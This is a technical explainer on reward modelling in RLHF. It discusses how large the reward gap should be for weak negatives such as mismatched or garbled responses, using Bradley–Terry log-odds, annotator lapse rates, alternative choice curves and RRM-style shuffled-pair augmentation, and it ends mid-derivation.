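# Weak negatives in preference data: how large should their reward gap be?

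## Reward models, reward gaps and two kinds of rejected response

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Language model developers use it in place of human judgment when asking people about every response would take too long. They may sample several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward, or train the language model to produce responses that earn higher rewards. This training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control.

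Reward models learn from comparisons in which annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training pushes the preferred response's reward above the other's, and the difference between the two rewards is the reward gap. The right size for this gap is a practical problem when the rejected response is one that hardly anyone would choose, such as a fluent answer to a different question.

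### Collecting preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Developers usually make a pair by sampling two responses from language models and asking an annotator to rate one against the other. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales without one. Developers often reduce these ratings to a binary label before training, so "slightly better" and "much better" count the same.

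*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such collection, a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons. The team drew responses from 17 language models and always paired responses from different models. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-point scale or marked both responses as invalid. The team dropped every pair that any annotator had marked as invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three judgments closest to one another, discarded the pair if those differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. It included ties in the release but did not train on them.

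A chosen response is only better than the alternative shown with it, as Lambert points out, and both may be wrong.

### From comparisons to rewards

Developers typically build a reward model by adding a small linear layer to a language model. The layer turns the model's internal state at the last token of the response into one number. The model scores each response separately, given the prompt, and only the training loss compares the scores.

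That loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength and assumes that a judge picks an item with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths combined. Lambert writes the strength of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as $e^{r(x,y)}$, where $r$ is the reward. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

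$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, so equal rewards predict a coin flip. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice:

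$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The quantity inside the outer brackets is the reward gap. The loss is 0.69 for a gap of 0, 0.05 for a gap of 3, and 3.05 for a gap of −3, where the model gives the rejected response the higher reward. Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

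Rewards have no fixed zero because the formula contains only their difference. Zhao proves this in one line by showing that a quantity $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, if added to every reward, cancels in the subtraction and leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Suppose a reward model gives two answers about the Moon rewards of 3 and 1, and two answers about cooking rice rewards of 10 and 8. It predicts the same preference in both cases, and the comparisons do not imply that the worse rice answer, at 8, beats the better Moon answer, at 3. Two rewards are comparable only if they share a prompt, so even the same rice answer's rewards under the rice question and the Moon question cannot be compared. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, note that this freedom lets rewards drift during training, and they add a penalty on large rewards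 to keep them near zero.

Some reward models, such as the pairwise ranking model in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), read both responses at once and directly output the probability that one is preferred over the other. They don't assign a separate reward to each response, but one can still recover a reward gap by applying the inverse of the logistic function to that probability.

### Weak and strong negatives

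A negative is a response that, compared with a reasonable response to the same prompt, loses more often than not. Its win rate $p$ is the share of these comparisons that it wins. A strong negative is a plausible response that usually loses but sometimes wins, say one time in four. A weak negative is a response that annotators would almost never prefer, so its win rate is close to zero. Win rates form a continuum, so any exact threshold between weak and strong is a convention.

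Consider the question "Why does the Moon have phases?" and five responses to it.

| | Response | Description | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The Sun always lights half of the Moon. As the Moon circles the Earth, we see more or less of the lit half." | Correct and clear | – |
| B | "So it's the Moon going round, and half is lit, always half, but from here it's a different amount of that half you get, is why." | Correct but clumsy | Strong negative |
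| C | "The Earth casts its shadow on the Moon, and the shadow covers a different part each night." | On topic but wrong | Strong negative |
| D | "Rinse the rice, add the water, and simmer it with the lid on until the water is gone." | A good answer to another question | Weak negative |
| E | "moon the of lit)) half 7 orbit orbit sees the the" | Garbled text | Weak negative |

C wins some comparisons because its mistake is common. An annotator who shares the mistake or is in a hurry may well prefer C to the clumsy B, and sometimes to A. A panel of astronomers would reject C every time, so for them it would be a weak negative. A response's win rate therefore depends on the annotators and the competing response as well as on its own text. Wang and colleagues, for instance, required annotators of science prompts to hold a relevant degree. The labels in the table assume annotators without special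 training.

D is a mismatched response, one written for a different prompt. Pairing responses with the wrong prompts is the most common way to make weak negatives, and it requires no new responses.

Ordinary preference data cannot measure win rates this small. If a negative wins one comparison in ten, five independent annotators will all reject it 59% of the time, making it look the same as a negative that never wins. In practice, developers identify weak negatives by how they made them.

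### "Weak", "easy" and "hard"

A negative is called "weak" because the comparison is easy for the reward model. The preference itself is very strong, and most annotators would rate A "much better" than E.

The term "weak negative" is not standard. Fan and colleagues use "weak labels" to mean noisy ones. Hoang's newsletter piece *LLM Agents Interview Questions #17* (2026) uses "weak-negative" in roughly the same sense as the table, for sloppy rejected responses that teach an evaluator only to detect bad grammar. Many researchers call negatives "easy" or "hard" instead.

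Those terms come from contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together and dissimilar items far apart. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained a face-recognition network on triplets made up of a photograph, another of the same person, and one of someone else. The loss fell to zero once the stranger's face was farther from the first photograph than the matching face was, by a set margin. Many triplets already meet that condition and contribute nothing to training, so they searched each batch for hard negatives, the strangers' faces that the network placed closest to the first photograph. The hardest negatives could make the network collapse early in training and give every face the same output. They therefore recommended "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the first photograph than the matching face is, but by less than the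 margin.

Hardness in this sense depends on the network's current state. *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* (2020) calls a triplet hard if the network currently rates the negative as more similar than the positive, and easy otherwise. Win rate depends on human choices, so a response that rarely wins can still be hard for the model. In *Avoiding Echo-Responses in a Retrieval-Based Conversation System*, Fedorenko, Smetanin and Rodichev (2017) trained a chatbot to select replies, using as negatives random replies from other conversations, which they note are almost always inappropriate. The trained model tended to repeat the user. Given "What is the purpose of living?", such a system might select "What is the purpose of existence?" When the candidates included users' messages as well as replies, the model ranked the message being answered about second on average. Few people would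 prefer an echo to a real answer, so an echo is a weak negative by win rate, even though the model ranked it near the top. After the team added users' messages as negatives, the average rank of the message being answered dropped to about twentieth.

The closest parallel to the five responses comes from document retrieval. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) trained a network to find passages that answer a question. They considered three kinds of negatives: random passages, passages that answer other questions, and passages that share many words with the question but lack the answer, which they found with BM25, a keyword-search formula. The second kind corresponds to D and the third to C. For each question, their best model used the passages that answer the other questions in the same training batch, known as in-batch negatives,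 plus one keyword match.

Later retrieval work explains why the combination helps. *Sentence-aware Contrastive Learning for Open-Domain Passage Retrieval* (2021) calls in-batch negatives "easy negatives". According to *Learning Diverse Document Representations with Deep Query Interactions for Dense Retrieval* (2022), these teach a network to tell topics apart, while hard negatives teach finer detail because they share the topic but don't answer the question. *Boosted Dense Retriever* (2021) notes that random negatives alone give poor results because the network separates them too easily. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) relates the speed of training to the chance that a random batch holds an informative negative, which is close to zero in a large collection.

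Research on language models has borrowed the terms "easy negative" and "hard negative" without agreeing on their meaning. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) takes the idea of hard negatives from retrieval and reports that harder ones produced better models on school mathematics. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) aims for negatives that can't be identified by superficial cues such as length or formatting. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) distinguishes easy from hard negatives by their wording. Both reverse the stance of the original text, but the hard ones keep most of its words.

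A mismatched response is a weak negative only if its original prompt is different enough from the new one. *CWM* (2026), which concerns the choice of actions in a simulated environment, classes actions taken from other tasks as hard negatives, whereas D is labelled weak. The difference is that the tasks in *CWM* are closely related. Its example is heating water in a task that requires cooling, which is a plausible mistake. Similarly, "The Earth casts its shadow on the Moon" correctly explains a lunar eclipse, but as an answer to the question about phases it is nearly identical to C.

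### Few weak negatives in ordinary data

Responses like D and E are rare in ordinary preference datasets because both responses in a pair usually come from a language model that was given the prompt. For this reason, Liu and colleagues assume that the rejected response is still acceptable for its prompt. Developers also like to collect comparisons on responses from the model family they are training, which tends to make the two responses similar. Lambert reproduces a comparison that ChatGPT showed him, in which the two responses had very similar content. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that in datasets such as HH-RLHF, an early collection from Anthropic, the chosen response is often only slightly better, along some dimension not recorded in the label.

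*HelpSteer3-Preference* is not necessarily an exception, even though the ratings in three of its four subsets cluster around "better" rather than "slightly better". An annotator can be firm about a choice that others would reverse, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the company supplying the annotators may have trained them to give strong judgments. Some weak negatives are probably included, for instance when a small model replies in the wrong language.

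The scarcity of mismatched responses is partly an advantage, since Zhao warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach only coarse distinctions. But it also means that the comparisons provide little information about D and E, whose rewards then depend on how the network happens to generalise from pairs such as A over B and A over C. A developer can add mismatched responses to the training data, but then has to decide how large a reward gap to aim for. Annotators would prefer C to D or E nearly every time, even though C is wrong, so both should score below C. The open question is whether they should score far below it or whether any gap is enough.

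## Deciding what gap to aim for

The Bradley–Terry model turns a reward gap into a probability, so running it backwards turns a win rate into a gap. If a negative beats the better response with probability $p$, the better response wins with probability $1-p$, and the gap that predicts this satisfies $\sigma(\text{gap}) = 1-p$. Solving for the gap gives

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{1-p}{p},$$

which is the logarithm of the odds against the negative, or the log-odds for short.

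The standard loss leads to the same number without anyone having to enter it. Over many comparisons of the same two responses, the average loss at a gap of $g$ is

$$L(g) = -(1-p)\ln\sigma(g) - p\,\ln\sigma(-g).$$

The slope of the loss is $\sigma(g) - (1-p)$, which is negative when the gap $g$ is below the log-odds, $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest when the gap equals the log-odds.

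| Win rate of the negative | Odds against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 999 to 1 | 6.9 |

Once the win rate is small, each tenfold drop adds about 2.3 to the gap, which is the argument for giving weak negatives a large gap. A strong negative that wins three comparisons in ten should score 0.85 below the better response, and a weak negative that wins one in a thousand should score 6.9 below it, about eight times as far. A reward model that scored the rice instructions (D) only 0.85 below the good answer about the Moon (A) would predict that three annotators in ten prefer the rice instructions.

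However, a reward model can miss this target by several units for a weak negative with little effect on its training loss. For a weak negative with a win rate of 0.001, the average loss is 0.008 at the correct gap of 6.9, 0.052 at a gap of 3 and 0.012 at a gap of 12. By contrast, for a strong negative that wins one time in four, a gap of 3 instead of the correct 1.1 raises the average loss by 0.24.

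### Negatives that never win

Suppose 300 annotators compare A with D and all of them choose A. A gap of $g$ gives this outcome a probability of $\sigma(g)^{300}$, which is 0.05 for a gap of 4.6, 0.74 for 6.9 and 0.99 for 10. This probability keeps rising towards 1 as the gap grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable, is infinite.

Ford published the general condition for finite estimates in 1957. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, restate it for sports teams. All the estimates are finite if and only if there is no way to divide the teams into two groups so that one group won every game between them. Hunter (2004) explains in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* that if one group won every such game, doubling the strength of all its members would always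 make the observed results more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. Doubling a team's strength adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to its reward, so lowering the losing group's rewards by another 0.69 always improves the fit.

One win for D over A would make D's gap finite. A win for D over the garbled text (E) would not, because D and E together would still have lost every comparison with the better responses. Butler and Whelan also cover pairs that no chain of wins connects in either direction. If D and E have both lost to A and have never been compared with each other, any probability from 0 to 1 that D beats E fits the data equally well.

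A reward model computes all rewards with one network instead of storing a separate strength for each response, but every increase in the gap between A and D still lowers the loss a little. The final gap therefore depends on when training stopped and on any penalty that holds the rewards down. If one reward model has a gap of 12 and another a gap of 8, the difference may have nothing to do with the annotators. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which directly trains a language model on preference pairs, has a similar problem with infinite gaps.

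The 300 losses give a lower bound on the gap, but no number of straight losses can give an upper bound. If D's true win rate were 0.01, it would lose 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so with 95% confidence the win rate is below about 0.01 and the gap is above about 4.6. Raising that lower bound to 6.9 would take about 3,000 comparisons without a win.

A prior assumption about win rates makes the estimate finite, but the assumption then determines the result. If all win rates are equally likely beforehand, 300 straight losses imply an average win rate of 1 in 302 and a gap of 5.7. The Jeffreys prior, which is equally conventional and amounts to adding half a win and half a loss, gives a gap of 6.4.

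### Measuring the gap in steps

Intermediate responses can help make up for the shortage of wins. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves a lemma for any model in which the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores. In a chain of three responses, two of the pairwise probabilities determine the third, because the score difference between the first and last responses is the sum of the differences along the chain.

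Suppose A beats the clumsy answer (B) in 70% of comparisons, B beats "It's because of the Sun" in 90%, and this vague reply beats D in 95%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the three reward gaps are 0.85, 2.2 and 2.9, so A's reward is 6.0 above D's. The odds multiply to 399 to 1, so D should beat A once in 400 comparisons.

Both sides win often enough at each step for the developer to measure the gap. With 300 comparisons per step, the 95% confidence interval for the total gap runs from about 5.3 to 6.7. If the developer instead used all 900 comparisons on A against D, D would win about twice on average, and there would be a one-in-ten chance that D never won, which would give only a lower bound on the gap.

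The precision depends on gaps adding up, which the 900 step-by-step comparisons do not test. Annotators' mistakes, the shape of the curve and the ease of some comparisons can each make that assumption false.

### Annotators who answer at random

Annotators sometimes click too fast or confuse the two sides. Let the lapse rate $\lambda$ be the share of judgments that are coin flips, however clear the comparison is. A negative with a true win rate of $p$ then has an observed win rate of

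$$p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{\lambda}{2} + (1-\lambda)\,p.$$

With a lapse rate of 10%, a response that no attentive annotator would choose still wins 5% of its comparisons. A plain Bradley–Terry fit to those results gives D, E and anything worse the same maximum gap of $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.9. The maximum is 4.6 at a lapse rate of 2%, and a gap of 6.9 requires a lapse rate of 0.2% or less.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) allowed for annotator error in their reward model. Contractors compared pairs of one-to-two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, taking three to five seconds on an average pair. The team assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers uniformly at random, reasoning that people have a constant chance of error that does not fall to zero even when the difference in reward is extreme. The predicted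 probability of preferring the first clip is then $0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(\text{gap})$, which stays between 0.05 and 0.95.

This correction limits the damage from a stray click. Under the plain loss, a comparison that D wins by accident adds a penalty about equal to the gap, and that penalty pulls the gap back towards 2.9. Under the corrected loss, the penalty cannot exceed $-\ln 0.05$, or 3.0.

But the correction caps only the predicted probability, not the gap. If D wins exactly 5% of the time, the best-fitting gap is infinite again. The evidence about wide gaps also becomes much weaker, because true win rates of 0.01 and 0.001 become observed rates of 0.059 and 0.051. It takes about 3,000 comparisons to separate those two by two standard errors. Christiano and colleagues then rescaled the rewards to a constant standard deviation before training the agent, so only the relative sizes of the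 gaps affected its training.

A developer can check for lapses by including some weak negatives among the comparisons, since almost every win for one is a lapse. The 300 straight losses in the earlier example would have a probability of about two in ten million at a lapse rate of 10%. They imply a lapse rate below about 2%.

Lapses shrink the measured gap less when it is measured in steps than when it is measured by direct comparison. At a lapse rate of 10%, the win rates of 70%, 90% and 95% would appear as 68%, 86% and 90.5%, and the gaps would sum to 4.8 instead of 6.0. That error is sizeable, but direct comparison would give only 2.9.

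### The shape of the curve

The gap formula assumes a logistic curve, as in the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert calls a useful approximation of human preferences. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader model that gives each response a probability distribution over scores. The derivation holds only under particular assumptions about those distributions.

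The main alternative goes back to a 1927 paper by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that each response's perceived quality varies from one judgment to the next according to a normal distribution, and that the annotator picks whichever response seems better at that moment. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), which tests theories of random choice, presents both the logistic and normal versions as models in which choice probabilities depend only on the difference in utility. "Utility" is the economists' term for an option's underlying value, and it corresponds to the reward here.

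The two curves use different units for the gap, so comparing them fairly requires dividing each gap by the same curve's gap at a win rate of 0.3.

| Win rate of the negative | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| 0.000001 | 16.3 | 9.1 |

The curves nearly agree for strong negatives, so ordinary preference data would hardly distinguish them. They diverge for weak negatives, which have almost no wins in the data to show which curve is right. The Cauchy curve, which has much heavier tails, is a more extreme example. It also rises smoothly and symmetrically from 0 to 1, but its reward gap for a win rate of 0.001 is 438 times its gap for a win rate of 0.3. Nobody proposes the Cauchy curve for reward models, but it shows how much the answer depends on the assumed tail.

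The step-by-step estimate has the same weakness. Win rates of 70%, 90% and 95% imply that D beats A once in 400 comparisons under the logistic curve, but about once in 3,600 under the normal curve.

A win rate of 0.001 thus corresponds to a reward gap of 6.9 under a Bradley–Terry model, but that number is not a fact about annotators. Both standard curves still place such a response at least five times as far below the preferred response as a negative that wins three times in ten, so the choice of curve affects the size of the gap more than it affects the case for a large gap.

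### Agreement and badness

A more serious objection to every curve of this kind is that a win rate measures how consistently annotators prefer one response, and a response can lose consistently while being hardly worse. Take a copy of A with one typo. Nearly everyone will choose the clean version, since nothing else distinguishes them. If the copy wins 2% of the time, it is 3.9 below A in log-odds. Answer C, which gives the Earth's shadow as the cause, is wrong, but if one annotator in four mistakenly prefers it to A, it is only 1.1 below A.

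The economist Gérard Debreu raised this problem in a 1960 review criticising the rule that extends the Bradley–Terry model to larger sets of options. Suppose a listener chooses a Debussy quartet over a recording of a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time, and a second, equally good recording of the symphony becomes available. The rule predicts that the quartet's share will fall to 43%, but one would expect the two recordings to split the symphony's 40% and leave the quartet at 60%.

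Amos Tversky's 1972 paper on choice includes an example that concerns pairs. Someone who is undecided between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome will almost certainly prefer Paris with a small cash bonus to Paris without it, but their choice between Paris with the bonus and Rome will stay close to 50/50. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent these preferences. Under the model, if Paris with the bonus beats plain Paris 99% of the time, and plain Paris ties with Rome, then Paris with the bonus must also beat Rome 99% of the time.

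Switching to the normal curve does not help, because the difficulty comes from giving each option a single number. Slovic, a psychologist who studied choices between equally valued options, observed that in most theories the probability of a choice depends only on the utilities of the two options, a property called simple scalability. *Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, which collects theorems on how similar options affect each other's chances, describes this as a property that a model of choice may or may not have.

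The typo example violates it in the same way. The copy with the typo should beat C about as often as A does, which is 75% of the time. Adding the gaps of 3.9 and 1.1 would put C 5.0 below A, and C would then win about one comparison in 150 against A instead of one in four. No set of three rewards can reproduce all three win rates. A Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of the three comparisons puts the copy with the typo 1.7 below A and C 2.1 below A. This understates both how often the copy with the typo loses to A and how often C beats A.

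Tversky's explanation was that people compare options one feature at a time. *Elimination by aspects*, a short reference entry on his theory, gives the example of a traveller who rules out every hotel with fewer than three stars, then narrows the rest by distance from the beach, then by reviews. Features that both options share don't affect the choice, so people always pick the Paris trip with the bonus over the one without it, but the bonus seldom determines whether they pick Paris or Rome.

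A later remedy keeps a single utility for each option and adds a second quantity for each pair. *Is Complexity the Problem?* describes this model, called moderate utility, which dates from 1976:

$$P(x \succ y) = F\!\left(\frac{u(x)-u(y)}{c(x,y)}\right).$$

Here $u$ is the utility, $F$ is an increasing curve such as the logistic, and $c(x,y)$ is the difficulty of comparing the two options. With the logistic curve, the log-odds equal the difference in utility divided by the difficulty. The typo's log-odds of 3.9 could come from a utility difference of 0.1 and a difficulty of about 0.026, while C's log-odds of 1.1 could come from a difference of 2.2 and a difficulty of 2. We can't separate utility difference from difficulty using only win rates against A, but we can tell which option in each pair has the higher utility, because in this model it is always the one that wins more than half the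 time.

Experiments support the idea that difficulty varies in this way. *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* (2024) proposes that two options are easier to compare if they share more features, for a given difference in value, and if one comes closer to being better in every respect. Measures based on these principles predicted errors and inconsistencies in people's choices between options with several attributes, between lotteries, and between payments at different times. The typo copy is easy to compare with the original on both counts. These were economic choices, though, and judging two long responses may involve other kinds of difficulty.

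D always loses to A because A is better in every respect that matters for the question. Similarity can't explain the losses, since D is not much like A. A's advantage in every respect also makes the comparison easy, so the log-odds may exaggerate how much worse D is. C might even do more harm than D, since a reader will discard D's rice instructions at once but may believe C's explanation about the Earth's shadow. Yet a reward that follows the win rates against A puts D several times as far below A as it puts C.

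Disagreement among annotators has a similar effect. If everyone slightly prefers one response, the log-odds are infinite, but if half the annotators strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, they are zero. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) notes that fitting one Bradley–Terry reward to many users' choices, and then training a language model with it, produces a model that reflects that population's preferences. The gap in such a reward combines how strongly people feel with how many of them agree.

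A defender of the log-odds can reply that a reward model is meant to predict choices, and that meeting the objection would mean measuring something annotators never reported. Near-copies are also uncommon in datasets such as *HelpSteer3-Preference*, where the two responses always come from different language models. And because a reward model is trained on each kind of flaw in many different pairings, the easy comparisons aren't the only ones that determine the gap, as the fitted value of 1.7 for the typo shows.

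That defence works better for typos than for mismatched responses. Mismatched responses lose to nearly everything, so they have no closer comparisons to reduce their gap. If a developer wants the reward to reflect how bad a response is, the win rate is the wrong measure, and ratings such as "slightly better" and "much better" are closer to the right one.

### Near-certain preferences and other predictions

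Wide gaps may also distort a reward model's predictions about other pairs. Xu and Kankanhalli illustrate this with three options, here called A, C and D. Suppose the data compare A with D and C with D, but never A with C. A beats D 99% of the time, and D beats C 2% of the time. Two reward models learn the second figure exactly, but one estimates the first at 99.99% and the other at 98.01%, each about one percentage point off.

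These two errors look minor, but they correspond to gaps of 9.2 and 3.9 between A and D. Both models put C 3.9 above D. One therefore places A 5.3 above C and predicts that A wins 99.5% of the time, while the other gives A and C equal rewards and predicts a coin flip. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96% for the first prediction, but their formula gives 99.5%.)

The cause is the flat end of the curve, where a large change in the gap barely changes the probability. A tiny error in the probability therefore becomes a large error in the gap, which carries over to other comparisons. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this happens with any smooth, symmetric, increasing curve from 0 to 1. For any number M, there are near-certain preferences at which a small change in one probability changes another by more than M times as much.

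Their formula for the Bradley–Terry model also shows that such cases are unusual when the two known probabilities are drawn at random. The third probability changes more than twice as fast as one of them in about 7% of cases, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3%. But comparisons with weak negatives are not random draws, because their probabilities are close to 0 or 1 by design.

To see whether trained language models behave this way, the same study used artificial datasets of preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, one animal was preferred to a second 99% of the time, the second was preferred to a third at a rate that varied from 0 to 100% across datasets, and the first and third were never compared. The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with DPO and then asked for its preferences 200 times. With a fairly small increase in how often the data preferred the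 second animal to the third, the model went from almost never choosing the first animal over the third to almost always choosing it. When the data preferred the first animal to the second only half the time, the change was gradual.

Some of the large swings occurred outside the range the theory predicts, and Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that existing biases in the language model or difficulties in training may be responsible. The experiment therefore supports the general warning more than the exact formula. It also used three options and stock phrases, which are much less varied than real preference data.

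Some reward models make near-certain predictions much more often than others. Xu and Kankanhalli scored 8,552 pairs from HH-RLHF, the early Anthropic dataset, with two public reward models. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave the chosen response at least a 99% probability of winning in 21% of pairs, and the much smaller reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2 did so in 2%.

The Nemotron model also gave the chosen response less than a 5% probability in 1,184 pairs. Based on the published counts, it disagreed with the annotators' label on at least a quarter of the pairs where it was more than 95% confident. If its gaps matched these annotators' log-odds, it would disagree on at most 5% of such pairs. Its gaps are therefore too wide to serve as log-odds for this dataset, though its developers may have trained it on the judgments of quite different annotators.

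Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers face a trade-off between representing near-certain preferences accurately and keeping the model's other predictions stable. They suggest accepting the instability in a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a limited domain, and weakening the strongest preferences in a general-purpose model. Collecting rankings of three or more responses would also reduce the instability, but would cost more.

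The danger of weak negatives depends on what else is in the data. The prediction for A and C is a coin flip because D is the only link between them. Direct comparisons of A with C would determine their reward gap, however low D's reward is. By this argument, adding some mismatched responses to a dataset full of ordinary comparisons is much safer than relying on them to rank good answers.

### Four possible targets

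A developer could try to match the gap to the log-odds, set a minimum gap, cap the gap, or require only that the preferred response get the higher reward.

When reward gaps match the log-odds, a gap of 2.2 predicts one loss in ten wherever it occurs, and the gaps for weak and strong negatives fit on one scale. But setting the target for a weak negative requires its win rate, which nobody has measured. Assuming one win in a hundred gives a gap of 4.6, and assuming one in a thousand gives 6.9. These guesses differ by more than the entire gap for a negative that wins one time in ten. Estimates made in steps narrow the range, provided the developer trusts the logistic curve and knows the lapse rate.

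Straight losses establish only a lower bound on the gap, so a minimum gap fits the evidence more closely. After 300 losses, a developer could require a gap of at least 4.6. This resembles the margin in *FaceNet*, where the loss fell to zero once the wrong face was far enough away. However, a minimum derived from a confidence bound oddly rises with the number of comparisons bought. It may be better to derive it from the strong negatives. If C belongs 1.1 below A and should beat D at least 95% of the time, then D belongs at least 4.0 below A. A minimum doesn't stop the gap from growing far beyond that.

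A cap would limit this growth, and several of the problems above are reasons to use one. Beyond a gap of 5, the predicted probability can rise by less than one percentage point, so a wider gap adds little to the prediction while making other predictions more fragile. A cap also limits the error that comes from treating agreement as a measure of badness. But a cap that is too low leaves too little difference between the rewards for weak and strong negatives. With a cap of 3, a strong negative with a gap of 2.2 is only 0.8 above the weakest possible response, and the model predicts that garbled text would beat it 31% of the time. The cap has to leave room below the worst strong negative, which again suggests a value above 4.

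The least demanding target is the correct order, which requires no win rate and no assumption about the tail. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly for later optimisation, and that the Bradley–Terry model is one of several ways to do this. The order is also the part of the reward that the objection about agreement doesn't affect, because moderate utility preserves it however difficult the comparison is.

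If only the order of the rewards has to be correct, a very small gap is enough, but errors in the reward model can reverse it. If each reward carries an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, two responses whose true gap is 0.5 will appear in the wrong order 36% of the time. With a true gap of 5, this happens about twice in 10,000 comparisons. Keeping the order correct on new prompts therefore requires some minimum gap in practice. The order is also insufficient for reinforcement learning, which works with average rewards. If a language model risks an occasional garbled response to get slightly better answers the rest of the time, whether its average reward rises depends on how far the garbled response's reward is below the others.

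## Adding mismatched responses to human preference data

Ordinary preference data contains so few responses like D that a developer who wants their rewards to meet any of these targets has to add some. Shuffling an existing dataset supplies them with almost no work, and a rule labels the new pairs instead of an annotator. Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2024 to train a model called RRM (robust reward model), but for a different purpose, which was to stop reward models from learning preferences that have nothing to do with the prompt.

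### Preferences that ignore the prompt

If both responses in every pair fit the prompt, a reward model can lower its loss using features of the responses alone, without learning whether they fit the prompt. In the dataset used for RRM, the chosen response was the longer one in about 60% of pairs. A model that uses only length and always scores the longer response 0.41 higher gets an average loss of 0.673, slightly better than the 0.693 it would get by giving every response the same reward. If longer responses won 80% of the time, a model using only length could bring the loss down to 0.50 and agree with the annotators on 80% of pairs.

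Some reward models behave as if the prompt mattered little. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a small reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions to mathematics problems. Its picks were right 66.5% of the time with the question in its input and 66.1% of the time without it. However, that model was trained on step-by-step solutions instead of preference pairs, and a worked solution often restates its question. The results in *Poolwise* (2026) are more reassuring. Several released reward models scored a response highest under its own prompt in 94 to 97% of cases, although the standard loss does nothing to make a response's scores comparable across prompts.

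### How RRM labels shuffled responses

Liu and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The signal $s$ is how much better one response serves the prompt than the other, so it depends on the prompt and both responses. The artifact $a$ covers length, formatting and stock phrases, and depends only on the responses. The signal affects the annotator's choice, and the question is whether the artifact does too.

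Ordinary preference data may not show whether choices depend on the signal or on an artifact such as length. Suppose the log-odds of a choice are $\beta_s s + \beta_a a$, where $s$ is how much better one response is and $a$ is how much longer it is. If $a = s$ in every pair, weights of 1 and 0 fit the data as well as weights of 0 and 1, and more pairs of the same kind don't help. Showing the same responses under a different prompt helps because it changes the signal but not the artifact.

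The method shuffles the dataset twice, which matches each example with two random others. Each prompt then has six responses, two written for it and four mismatched ones. These form 15 possible pairs. The original pair keeps the annotators' label. In eight pairs, only one response fits the prompt, and it is labeled as preferred. In the other six, neither response fits, and the pair is labeled a tie.

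For the Moon question, the correct answer A is the chosen response and the Earth's-shadow answer C is the rejected one. If one partner is the question about cooking rice, then under the rules A and C both beat the rice instructions D, and D ties with the worse of the two rice answers. C beats D despite being wrong because the method assumes that rejected responses are still acceptable.

The shuffling exactly balances artifacts such as length and formatting, because every response wins four comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. With all 15 pairs in the training data, a reward model given only length would do best with a reward gap of about 0.03 between longer and shorter responses, instead of 0.41.

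But a reward model that uses the prompt could predict all the new labels correctly and still be biased toward length. It would score fitting responses far above mismatched ones and ignore length among the mismatched ones, but still score the longer of two fitting responses higher. Liu and colleagues give a short proof that the added examples remove the artifact's arrow, but the proof doesn't rule out this kind of model. Only experiments can show whether a model that learns to ignore length among mismatched responses also ignores it among ordinary ones.

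### Ties between weak negatives

Losses to better responses don't determine how two weak negatives compare with each other, but the tie rule does. For a model that gives each response its own reward, the loss for a tie at a gap of $g$ is

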